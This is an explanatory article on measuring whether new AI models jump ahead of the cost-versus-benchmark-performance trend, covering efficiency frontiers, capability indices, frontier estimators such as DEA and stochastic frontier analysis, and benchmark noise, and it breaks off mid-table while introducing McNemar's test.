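# Detecting Jumps in AI Efficiency: When a New Model Departs from the Cost and Performance Trend

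## What an AI efficiency frontier is and what counts as a jump

An AI efficiency frontier is the best score available on a test of AI models at each level of cost, on a given date. It is also the lowest cost at which a buyer can get each score. The frontier moves outward every few months, as developers release models that score higher for the same money or cost less for the same score. Researchers use earlier models to estimate the usual pace of this movement, called the trend, and then check whether a new model fits it. A jump is a departure from the trend that is larger than measurement noise and the scatter among past models can explain.

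Improvement alone is therefore weak evidence of a jump. A model that halves the price of a given level of performance may be a breakthrough, or it may be roughly on trend for its release date. Telling the two apart requires a careful choice of what to count as cost and what scale to measure performance on.

### Tokens, prices and the cost of a benchmark run

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Companies that sell access to models post prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the customer sends), a higher rate for output (what the model writes) and a much lower rate for cached input (text the provider has already processed and stored). OpenAI explains that the bill is the number of tokens of each type multiplied by that type's rate, added up. In OpenAI's price list, *Flagship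 models*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10.

Posted prices are a poor guide to what a piece of work costs, because models differ in how much they write. One can instead measure the cost by running a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and adding up the charges. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and publishes the results, divides the total cost of running its Intelligence Index, a bundle of benchmarks, by the number of tasks. This cost per task can differ a lot between models with the same posted prices. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and both scored 53 on the index. But Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26, according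 to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), largely because Astra wrote about a third as many tokens.

Customers can also choose how much computation a model uses before it answers. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the highest used eleven times as many output tokens as the lowest. A single model can therefore appear as several points on a plot of cost against performance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost per task against score on a set of interactive puzzles and joins each model's points with a line.

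### Records, efficiency and four kinds of event

Put cost per task on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical. A model is on the frontier if no other model does at least as well for less money. (How to draw the line between and beyond the models is a choice among estimators, and it affects the answer.)

Suppose model A scores 30% at $0.10 per task, model B scores 50% at $1, and nothing else on the market beats either. Model C then scores 70% at $10. That is a record score, but it is roughly what the trend from A to B predicts for a model ten times as expensive as B, so C is not more efficient. Model D scores 50% at $0.10. It is more efficient because it matches B's score at a tenth of the price, even though it doesn't set a record.

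C did raise the best score available for $10 or less, from 50% to 70%, since no earlier model was sold at $10. We can say that C only added a point to the existing frontier if we extend that frontier past its most expensive model, but with two points that is close to guesswork.

Real releases are harder to classify because one model can have several effort settings, each with its own score and cost. At the top effort setting, Fable 5.1 looked like C when it came out. Artificial Analysis gave it 66, a record on the version of the index then in use, against 62 for its predecessor, Fable 5, and put its cost per task 20% higher, at $3.76 against $3.14. One setting down, Fable 5.1 scored 65 at $2.72, which beats Fable 5 on both score and cost. Claude Opus 5 was cheaper still at $2.34, with a slightly lower score of 63.

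A frontier is specific to a benchmark, so whether a model has jumped it depends on the benchmark used. Astra looked like D on a revised index, where it tied for first place at about 40% of the cost and led OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by six points. On the earlier version of the index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks*, Astra performed much like GPT-5.6 Sol, and its higher prices outweighed its savings in tokens.

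Headlines about new models tend to conflate four events. The first is the release of a model like C, which is better but more expensive and sits further along the existing frontier. The second is an outward move of the frontier by as much as the trend predicts. The third is a level shift, a one-time step after which progress continues at the old rate. The fourth is a slope change, a lasting change in the rate itself.

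The fixed-score price, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a chosen score on a given date, makes the differences easy to see. Say that the price of a 50% score starts at $1, when B is released, and that on past form it falls tenfold a year. These are invented numbers:

| What happens after B's release | Price of a 50% score after 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Only a better, dearer model appears | $1.00 | $1.00 |
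| The frontier keeps to its trend | $0.32 | $0.03 |
| Level shift at month 6, worth half a year of progress | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Slope change at month 0: tenfold every 6 months | $0.10 | $0.001 |

Model D's price of $0.10 is exactly on trend if D arrives a year after B, but the same model at that price would be half a year early, and a candidate for a jump, if it arrived after six months.

The last two rows agree at six months but differ tenfold a year later. So even when one model is striking, we need results from later models to tell whether progress has taken a one-time step or sped up permanently.

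### Why the axes are not ordinary ones

Analysts usually plot cost on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Artificial Analysis' *All Releases* plots its frontier this way. One reason is the range of prices. On one of OpenAI's discounted tiers, a million output tokens cost $25 from GPT-6 Astra and $0.25 from GPT-6 Luna, and an ordinary axis would crowd the cheap models together at the left edge. The better reason is that price changes compound. A fall from $10 to $5 is as much progress as a fall from ten cents to five, and the two look the same on a log scale. A price that falls by a steady percentage each year becomes a straight line, which makes a departure from it much easier to spot.

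Scores need a different treatment, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Near the ends a point means something else than it does in the middle. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, whereas going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. The usual remedy is the logit transform, which replaces a score p (written as a fraction) with the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

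On a logit scale, a score of 50% becomes 0, and the step from 98% to 99% is more than seventeen times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. Recent economic work on AI commonly uses this transform. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) both fit benchmark scores on a logit scale.

The logit of a perfect score is infinite, so researchers have to clip scores before they transform them, and the result depends on where they clip. The depreciation paper clips at 99.5%, which turns a perfect score into 5.3. A limit of 99.9% would turn it into 6.9. When a model gets a perfect score on a nearly saturated benchmark, the size of its apparent jump can therefore depend on the limit the analyst chose. Many benchmarks also have a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. Guessing gets 25% on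 multiple-choice questions with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep even a flawless model from a perfect score.

Transforming scores cannot recover a difference that the tasks never measured. Ho, Denain and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind give the example of two early OpenAI language models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Comparing models that far apart requires many benchmarks of different difficulty and a way to combine their results.

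### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supplied such a way, and it became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They borrowed from item response theory, a body of statistics from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Every model m gets one number for its capability, C. Every benchmark b gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then

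score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In educational testing, this is the chance that a student answers one question correctly. Ho and colleagues applied it to a benchmark's average score because results for single questions are often unavailable, so here it is the share of the benchmark's questions that the model should get right. When capability equals difficulty, that share is 50%. Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(score) = α(C − D), a straight line. The index is, in effect, the logit of the score adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

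Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same models should score 39% and 59%. A steeper benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models sharply near its difficulty but barely distinguishes them elsewhere.

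A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which is possible because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. The scale's origin and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI puts the first GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

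The ECI fit does not use release dates, so a straight-line rise in capability over time would not be an artifact of the method. The fit also leaves out price. A jump in the ECI is therefore a jump in what the best models can do, and it may come entirely from models that are more expensive as well as better.

One number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. If a developer concentrates on coding, whether its model appears to be a jump could therefore depend on how many coding benchmarks are included.

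### Time horizons

The other widely used scale has a more natural unit. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, where length means the time that a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human professionals on software tasks that ran from seconds to many hours, had AI models attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and fitted a curve for each model:

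chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β governs how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled about every 207 days. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

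A model with a two-hour time horizon may always complete some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. METR warns that its present tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, which is a serious limit for the newest models.

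A doubling of the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve in place of the straight line. They found that tasks between about two and thirty minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model whose horizon crossed this range would seem to have jumped even though its underlying ability had risen only a little. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

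### Measuring a jump in years

An older and cruder measure works on any of these scales. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, looked through the history of technology for sudden advances and expressed the size of each as the number of years by which it came early:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past yearly progress − years since the last value

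AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential growth, the same calculation uses logarithms. Model D, released six months after B at a tenth of the cost, made a year of progress in that time, a discontinuity of half a year.

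AI Impacts called a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of more than 100 years "large". Across 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, its researchers counted 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. They judged only 20 of the 88 to be "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was regular enough to make the new point surprising. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both robust and large. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts overstate how common jumps are in general.

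Measuring a jump by how early a model arrives relative to the trend works well for AI, but thresholds as long as ten years do not. When the horizon doubles every 207 days, a model's horizon would have to be about 200,000 times the trend value to arrive ten years early, so it makes more sense to measure AI jumps in months.

The answer also depends heavily on the trend one assumes. The steamship Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate rises over time. A jump can also coincide with the start of a faster trend. In 1987 a new superconductor raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then climbed by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Researchers at AI Impacts did not assume a new, faster trend after one discontinuity, but they generally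 did after two in a row. They judged by eye, without a statistical test, whether a departure was clear enough to count as robust.

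## Estimating the frontier and measuring a new model's distance from it

The costs and scores of older models give only separate points, so an analyst has to estimate where the frontier runs between them to measure how far a new model lies beyond it. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, for farms, hospitals, police precincts and post offices. They describe a producer as turning inputs into outputs. Here the producer is an AI model, the input is its cost per task and the output is its benchmark score.

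The usual measure of distance goes back to 1957 and the Cambridge economist Michael Farrell, whose analysis of business efficiency Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, describe as his most lasting achievement. Farrell's measure is the proportion to which a producer could shrink its inputs and still make what it makes now. With cost as the only input, that is

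θ = C(s) / c

where c is the model's cost, s is its score, and C(s) is the frontier cost, the lowest price at which a score of s or better is available. A θ of 1 puts the model on the frontier. A θ of 0.5 means that the same score is available for half the money.

The hard part is C(s). Estimators differ in what they assume about the gaps, and the assumptions can matter more than the data. A made-up market with five models and one newcomer shows by how much:

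| | Existing | Existing | Existing | Existing | Existing | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1 | $3 | $10 | $2 |
| Score | 40% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 78% | 74% |

### The free disposal hull

The most cautious estimator assumes only that waste is possible. If someone can get 70% for $3, then someone can also get 70% for $4, or 65% for $3. Economists call this free disposability, and the frontier that follows from it is the free disposal hull (FDH), which Deprins, Simar and Tulkens introduced in 1984. In the notation of Daouia, Florens and Simar (2009), in *Regularization of Nonparametric Frontier Estimators*, slightly adapted, it is

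C(s) = the smallest c_i among models i with s_i ≥ s

The frontier cost of a score is the price of the cheapest model that scores at least that high, so FDH is the same as the fixed-score price. On a plot, the FDH frontier looks like a staircase, with a step at each model that no other model beats.

The new model scores 74%. The $10 model is the only other one that scores at least that high, so C(74) is $10 and the new model costs one-fifth as much as the frontier.

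This result is generous because the FDH frontier stays at $10 for every score above 70% and up to 78%. A model that scored 71% for $9 would therefore count as an advance, although it costs three times as much as the $3 model and scores only one point higher. When models are sparse, a model that only fills a gap between them counts as progress under FDH.

### Data envelopment analysis

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) fills the gaps with straight lines. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, developed it to evaluate public programmes, such as schools, whose results have no market price. Their examples of a school's outputs include arithmetic scores, attitudes towards the community and the ability to tread water. Nobody knows how many points of arithmetic a length of treading water is worth, so they gave each school the weights that put it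 in the best light:

maximise (weighted outputs of this school) / (weighted inputs of this school)

on condition that no school in the comparison gets a ratio above 1 with the same weights. A school that falls short of 1 even on its own best weights is inefficient.

Charnes and colleagues called the result "relative efficiency". An engineer can compare the heat from a furnace with the most heat its fuel could give, but an economist usually has no theoretical maximum and has to compare producers with one another. Anyone measuring AI efficiency also has to compare models with one another, because nobody knows the least computation that a 70% score requires.

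The ratio problem converts into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. For a model with cost c and score s, it is

minimise θ

subject to Σ λ_j c_j ≤ θc

Σ λ_j s_j ≥ s

λ_j ≥ 0 for every existing model j

The λs are the proportions of each existing model in a blend. The programme finds the cheapest blend that matches the model's score, and θ is the cost of that blend divided by the model's own cost.

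As it stands, the programme lets the λs add up to anything, so it can scale a model up or down by any factor. This assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the outputs, which makes some sense for a bakery but not for a benchmark. In the example, 1.85 copies of the $0.10 model would score 74% for 18.5 cents, so the new model gets a θ of only 0.09 and looks almost eleven times too expensive. Under this assumption, the $0.10 model is the only efficient one on the market. With one input and one output, assuming constant returns amounts to ranking models by points per dollar, and the cheapest weak model nearly always ranks first.

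This has happened in published studies. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022) applied DEA to 14 language models, several of them trained at more than one learning rate. The inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and the outputs were processing speed and the average score on GLUE, a set of nine tests of English comprehension. Under constant returns, only two models were efficient, both simple baseline classifiers, with GLUE averages of 41% and 59%. RoBERTa-base had the best average, 83%, but its θ was 0.50. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also assumed constant returns in its analysis of posted token prices and found 2 of 318 models on the frontier, both priced at one cent per million tokens.

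The remedy is one more line in the programme, which Banker, Charnes and Cooper added in 1984:

Σ λ_j = 1

Under this version, which economists call variable returns to scale, a blend must be a weighted average of existing models, so its score cannot exceed the best score on the market. A θ of 1 is not enough to make a model efficient. A second model at $0.10 that scored 35% would also get θ = 1, because no weighted average costs less than $0.10, even though it is worse than the $0.10 model that scores 40%. Analysts therefore also require, as Charnes and colleagues did, that no blend do at least as well as the model on every input and output and better on at least one. When Zhou and colleagues switched to variable returns, the frontier gained RoBERTa-base and a slimmed-down relative that averaged 81.5%. FDH uses the same programme but requires one λ to equal 1 and all the others to equal 0,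 so each model is compared only with real models, not blends.

With variable returns, the cheapest way to reach 74% in the example is an equal blend of the $3 model and the $10 model. It scores (70 + 78)/2 = 74 and costs (3 + 10)/2 = $6.50, which is 6.50/2 = 3.25 times as much as the new model.

A customer can buy this blend by sending a random half of the tasks to each model, which gives an average cost of $6.50 and an average score of 74%. That is a strong argument for DEA over FDH, at least when the score is an average over many separate tasks. Blending doesn't help a customer with a single hard task.

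### Raw price or log price

Analysts plot cost on a log scale, so they may well draw the frontier's straight segments on that scale too. The midpoint between $3 and $10 is then the geometric mean, √(3 × 10) = $5.48, and the new model's advantage shrinks to about 2.7 times. No mixture of existing models reaches this point, since a mixture with an average cost of $5.48 scores only about 72.8%. The log frontier is instead based on a guess that a developer who can build a $3 model and a $10 model could also build one in between, at a cost that follows the usual proportional pattern.

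Changing the axis also changes which models count as efficient. On a raw price axis, all five models are on the frontier because each extra point of score costs more than the one before. On a log price axis, the $1 model is no longer on the frontier. The segment from the $0.50 model to the $3 model reaches the $1 model's score of 60% at about $0.91, so the $1 model has a θ of 0.91, even though no model on the market beats it.

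The distances also depend on the direction of measurement. Farrell's ratio holds the score fixed and compares costs. One can equally hold the cost fixed at $2 and compare scores:

| Frontier | Cost of a 74% score | New model is cheaper by | Best score for $2 | New model leads by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDH | $10.00 | 5 times | 60.0% | 14.0 points |
| DEA, raw price | $6.50 | 3.25 times | 65.0% | 9.0 points |
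| DEA, log price | $5.48 | 2.7 times | 66.6% | 7.4 points |

Within the range of existing models, a frontier drawn with straight segments in raw price always lies on or beyond the FDH staircase, and one drawn with straight segments in log price always lies on or beyond the raw-price frontier. FDH therefore gives the largest estimate of a newcomer's advantage and log-price DEA the smallest. Putting the scores on a logit scale as well makes little difference here, moving the log-price DEA estimate from 2.74 to 2.66.

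The programme above multiplies the input by θ. If the input is a log cost, the result depends on whether prices are in dollars or cents. Subtracting log costs and converting the difference back into a ratio of prices, as in the table, avoids this problem.

None of these figures shows a jump on its own. Determining whether the new model is also ahead of the trend requires a statistical test.

### Leaving the new model out

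All the distances in the table compare the new model with a frontier that excludes it. This is the idea behind super-efficiency, a variant of DEA that removes a producer from the reference set before scoring it. If the new model were included, its θ would be exactly 1 on all three frontiers, whether it was slightly better than the other models or a hundred times better. With the new model excluded, θ can rise above 1, and the excess measures how far the model is beyond the frontier, which is needed to analyze jumps.

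The textbook exclusion is too narrow for AI models that come with several effort settings. All of a new model's settings must be left out of the reference set together, or the results for one setting will hide another's improvement over earlier models. The reference prices should also date from just before the release, since competitors may cut their prices in response.

Super-efficiency cannot measure the cost advantage of a model that scores higher than every existing model or blend. Suppose that the new model scored 80%. No existing model or blend reaches 80%, so the programme has no solution and the cost advantage is undefined. The analyst can still measure the lead in points at a given cost, but not for a model cheaper than anything on the market. Models with record scores or record low prices attract the most attention, and for these the method provides at most one of the two measures.

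*CP-AGENT*, a recent study of coding agents, illustrates both problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CP-AGENT*, built a system that helps a language model to test and repair its answers to competitive programming problems. They used variable-returns DEA to compare it with other systems on cost per problem and on the share of problems solved. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat as the underlying model, the results were:

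| System | Cost per problem | Problems solved | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | $0.0012 | 25.8% | 1 |
| Reflexion | $0.0068 | 37.1% | 1 |
| CodeSim | $0.0150 | 40.1% | 0.956 |
| AlphaCodium | $0.0230 | 26.9% | 0.074 |
| CP-Agent | $0.0354 | 48.5% | 1 |

Wang and colleagues report that CP-Agent is on the frontier with all three underlying models tested. But it also solved the most problems in each comparison, and under variable returns a system with the top score is always on the frontier, so CP-Agent would have stayed there at a hundred times the price. Without CP-Agent in the reference set, no system reaches 48.5%, so it has no super-efficiency score for cost. The data do support calling it a new point further along the frontier, since it solved 8.4 points more than CodeSim at 2.4 times the cost.

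CodeSim has a θ of 0.956 under DEA because a blend of Reflexion and CP-Agent solves the same share of problems for 4.4% less. It would be efficient under FDH, since no other system beats it on both cost and share of problems solved. Drawing the DEA segments in log cost lowers CodeSim's θ to 0.67 and moves Reflexion off the frontier, with a θ of 0.94.

### Small samples and bad prices

The true frontier is the lowest cost at which existing techniques could deliver each score, whether or not anyone sells such a model. If the data contain no errors, each model's score can be achieved at its price, so the FDH estimate is never below the true minimum cost. When the data include few models, the estimate is usually much too high.

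Suppose the true minimum cost of reaching some score is $1, and the prices of models that reach it are randomly and evenly distributed between $1 and $11. With n such models, the cheapest will cost 1 + 10/(n + 1) dollars on average, which is $3 with four models, $2 with nine and $1.10 with ninety-nine. Even if techniques have not changed, the next model has a 1 in n + 1 chance of undercutting all the others, so with four existing models, one new model in five would advance the estimated frontier by luck alone.

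DEA has the same bias in a milder form, because its line segments extend into the gaps between models. This holds only if, as DEA assumes, each extra point on the true frontier costs at least as much as the one before. The assumption fails if, for example, passing 70% takes an expensive new technique but reaching 78% then costs little more. A segment can then lie above the true frontier, at scores that nobody could achieve for that price.

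More data reduces the error slowly, and even more slowly when the analyst adds benchmarks. *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation* (Cazals, Florens and Simar, 2000) sets out the usual theory, in which the error of FDH falls in proportion to n^(−1/(1+q)), where n is the number of producers and q the number of outputs. Halving the error takes four times as many models with one benchmark and sixteen times as many with three. Zhou and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that DEA needs at least twice as many producers as inputs and outputs combined, but that minimum only prevents DEA from classifying nearly all producers as efficient and is far too small for estimating the frontier precisely.

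Errors in the data have the opposite effect. An envelope runs through the most extreme points, so it keeps every score inflated by luck and every unrealistically low price. Suppose the example includes a sixth model that scores 75% and has a sustainable price of $2, but is listed at $0.20 because of a misplaced decimal point or a launch promotion. The FDH cost of a 74% score falls from $10 to $0.20, and the new model goes from 5 times cheaper than the frontier to 10 times more expensive. The bad entry also removes the $0.50, $1 and $3 models from the frontier. In an ordinary regression, one bad point in six would distort the result but would not determine it by itself.

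### Partial frontiers

Cazals and colleagues proposed a way to make the frontier less dependent on single points. Their order-m frontier replaces the cheapest model overall with the cheapest in a random handful. Take all the models that score at least s, draw m of them at random (the same one may come up twice), note the lowest price, and average this over all possible draws:

C_m(s) = expected value of min(c_1, …, c_m), given scores of at least s

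No simulation is necessary. If n models qualify and their prices in ascending order are c(1), c(2), …, c(n), then

C_m(s) = c(1) + Σ [(n − j)/n]^m × (c(j+1) − c(j)), summed over j from 1 to n − 1

In the five-model market, three models score at least 60%, at $1, $3 and $10. With m = 2, the frontier cost of scoring 60% is 1 + (2/3)² × 2 + (1/3)² × 7 = $2.67. It falls to $1.29 with m = 5 and $1.03 with m = 10, approaching the FDH value of $1. A small m gives a stable benchmark well inside the frontier, and increasing m brings it closer to FDH but makes it more fragile. Cazals and colleagues suggest trying several values of m.

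Adding the mispriced $0.20 model back lowers the FDH cost for a 60% score from $1 to $0.20, a fall of 80%. The order-2 cost falls from $2.67 to $1.59, or 40%, so it is less sensitive to the mispriced model but still substantially affected.

A quantile frontier uses a percentile instead of a random handful of models. For example, it might set the frontier at the price that only 5% of qualifying models undercut. According to Daouia and colleagues, quantile frontiers withstand a larger share of bad data than order-m frontiers, but they resist outliers less well once the bad data exceed that share.

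Both methods need many models to average over, and few AI models score near the top. Only one existing model in the example scores 74% or more, so the order-m cost of a 74% score is $10 whatever the value of m. Cazals and colleagues tried their method on about 10,000 French post offices. Daouia and colleagues, who refined it, warn that an older way of estimating how thinly producers are spread near the frontier gives disappointing results with fewer than about 1,000 observations. An analyst of AI models typically has dozens, with perhaps three or four near the top. Partial frontiers are therefore most useful for mid-range scores, where there are many models.

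*Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* points out that an unusually high output is desirable in production but calls for caution because it may be a measurement error. A jump in AI efficiency also looks like an outlier. Robust methods are appropriate for estimating the old frontier, where one unusual point should not set the standard, but applying them to the new model risks discarding a real jump.

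### Stochastic frontier analysis

FDH and DEA treat every gap between a model and the frontier as inefficiency. Stochastic frontier analysis (SFA), which Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt proposed in 1977, allows for luck and error as well. For costs the model is

ln c_i = ln C(s_i) + v_i + u_i

Here v_i is noise, which may be positive or negative and usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_v. The term u_i is inefficiency, which can only raise the cost and so is never negative. A common choice for u_i is the half-normal distribution with scale σ_u, a bell curve with its left half folded onto the right. Noise can then put a model's observed cost below the frontier without the frontier having to move to fit it.

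The analyst also has to choose a formula for C(s), such as

ln C(s) = a + b × logit(s) − g × t

where t is the release date and g the yearly rate at which the frontier cost falls. This is an attractive feature for the study of jumps, because a single regression estimates the frontier and its trend together. The price is a set of strong assumptions. As Cazals and colleagues explain, separating noise from inefficiency requires the analyst to restrict the shape of the frontier and the distributions in advance.

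A computer fits the model by maximum likelihood, meaning that it looks for the parameter values under which the observed costs would have been most probable. With half-normal inefficiency, the combined error e = v + u has the density

f(e) = (2/σ) × φ(e/σ) × Φ(k × e/σ)

where σ² = σ_u² + σ_v², k = σ_u/σ_v, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. When k is zero the curve is symmetrical. As k grows it develops a longer tail on the expensive side. This lopsidedness is the only thing in the data that distinguishes inefficiency from noise, and it takes many observations to measure.

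If noise and inefficiency contribute equally to the variance, the combined error has a skewness (the standard measure of lopsidedness) of about 0.35. The standard error of a sample's skewness is roughly √(6/n), or 0.5 for 24 models, so about one sample in four of that size will be skewed in the wrong direction by chance. In those samples, the best fit sets inefficiency to zero, and the estimated frontier is just the models' average cost. A sample needs about 190 models for the expected skewness to reach twice its standard error.

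A large sample doesn't help if few of its members are near the frontier. The half-normal distribution often used for inefficiency peaks at zero, so using it means assuming that efficient producers are the most common kind. AI markets tend to have a few leaders and many followers. With such data, the maximum-likelihood estimate may place the frontier near the most efficient followers and treat the leaders' advantage as random error. A new model that beats this estimated frontier may only have caught up with the leaders.

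*Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (Zheng, Worku and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in health economics. It compares methods using countries' life expectancy and income per person, where the frontier is the longest life expectancy attainable at each income. The standard SFA frontier lay far below the best-performing countries. DEA did no better, giving a frontier on which life expectancy did not change with income. The paper attributes these results to outliers, since a few can distort the whole frontier in either method.

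Their own version of SFA uses a flexible curve for the frontier, accepts a known measurement error for each observation, and trims outliers automatically. The ability to use known errors would suit benchmark data well, because an analyst can often calculate a score's sampling error from the number of questions. Trimming is risky in a search for jumps unless it is applied only to the older models, because a new model that jumps can look like an outlier.

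### Separating catch-up from frontier movement

Most releases fall short of the frontier but still change the market. Charnes and colleagues suggested that DEA could detect technological change by treating the same producer as a different one in each period. The Malmquist index builds on this kind of comparison. It splits a producer's improvement from one date to another into catching up with the frontier and movement of the frontier itself.

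Let C₀ and C₁ be the frontier costs at the two dates, and let a developer's model go from cost c₀ and score s₀ to cost c₁ and score s₁. Then

catch-up = [C₁(s₁)/c₁] / [C₀(s₀)/c₀]

frontier movement = √( [C₀(s₀)/C₁(s₀)] × [C₀(s₁)/C₁(s₁)] )

Malmquist index = catch-up × frontier movement

Catch-up is the change in the model's θ. Frontier movement is the geometric mean of the factors by which the frontier cost has fallen at the old score and at the new one, since the frontier may have moved further at one score than at the other.

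Suppose that a sixth developer sells a 70% score for $6 when the frontier price is $3, so its θ is 0.5. The new $2 model scores 74%, so its arrival lowers the staircase price of a 70% score to $2. The sixth developer then cuts its price to $4. Its θ is still 0.5, so catch-up is 1 and the price cut has only kept pace with the frontier. Frontier movement is 3/2 = 1.5, and the index is therefore also 1.5. If the developer had cut its price to $2 instead, catch-up would have been 2 and the index 3.

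Only the frontier term of the Malmquist index matters for a study of jumps. The full index can be large when many models behind the frontier get cheaper at once, even if the frontier does not move.

Du calculated the index for posted token prices and found that productivity rose by a factor of 4.107 between the first and last quarters of 2024. Frontier movement accounted for almost all of the gain, with a factor of 4.133, against 0.994 for catch-up. Over the following year frontier movement was exactly 1.000, which would mean progress had stopped. These figures share the weaknesses of the estimated frontier. Du's DEA assumes constant returns, so the models with the most points per dollar define the frontier, and better but more expensive models barely affect it. Because the input is a posted price, a cut in a provider's profit margin also looks the same as a better technique.

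## How noisy benchmark scores and capability indices are

In the made-up market above, the new $2 model scored 74%, so the staircase frontier compared it with the $10 model, which costs five times as much. If its true score were 70%, the frontier would compare it with the $3 model, which costs only 1.5 times as much. Benchmark scores are often off by four points, for several reasons.

### The luck of the questions

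A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. A model that would get a share p of all such questions right will do a little better or worse on any particular N of them. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 64% to 76%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

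High scores are less certain than mid-range scores on the logit scale, which analysts often use to fit trends. The standard error on that scale is 1/√(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of questions and p is the score. It rises from 0.15 at a score of 70% to 0.51 at 98%, even though the standard error at 98% is only 1 percentage point on the original scale.

If two models answer separate sets of 200 questions and both score around 70%, each score has a standard error of about 3.24 points. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6 points, so a gap of less than about nine points could easily be luck.

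### Comparing models on the same questions

Analysts can do much better by giving both models the same questions. If the set happens to be easy, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly changes. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, takes advantage of this by looking only at the questions on which the models disagree. Suppose the results on 200 questions are:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
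|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 132 | 8 |
| Old model wrong | 20 | 40 |

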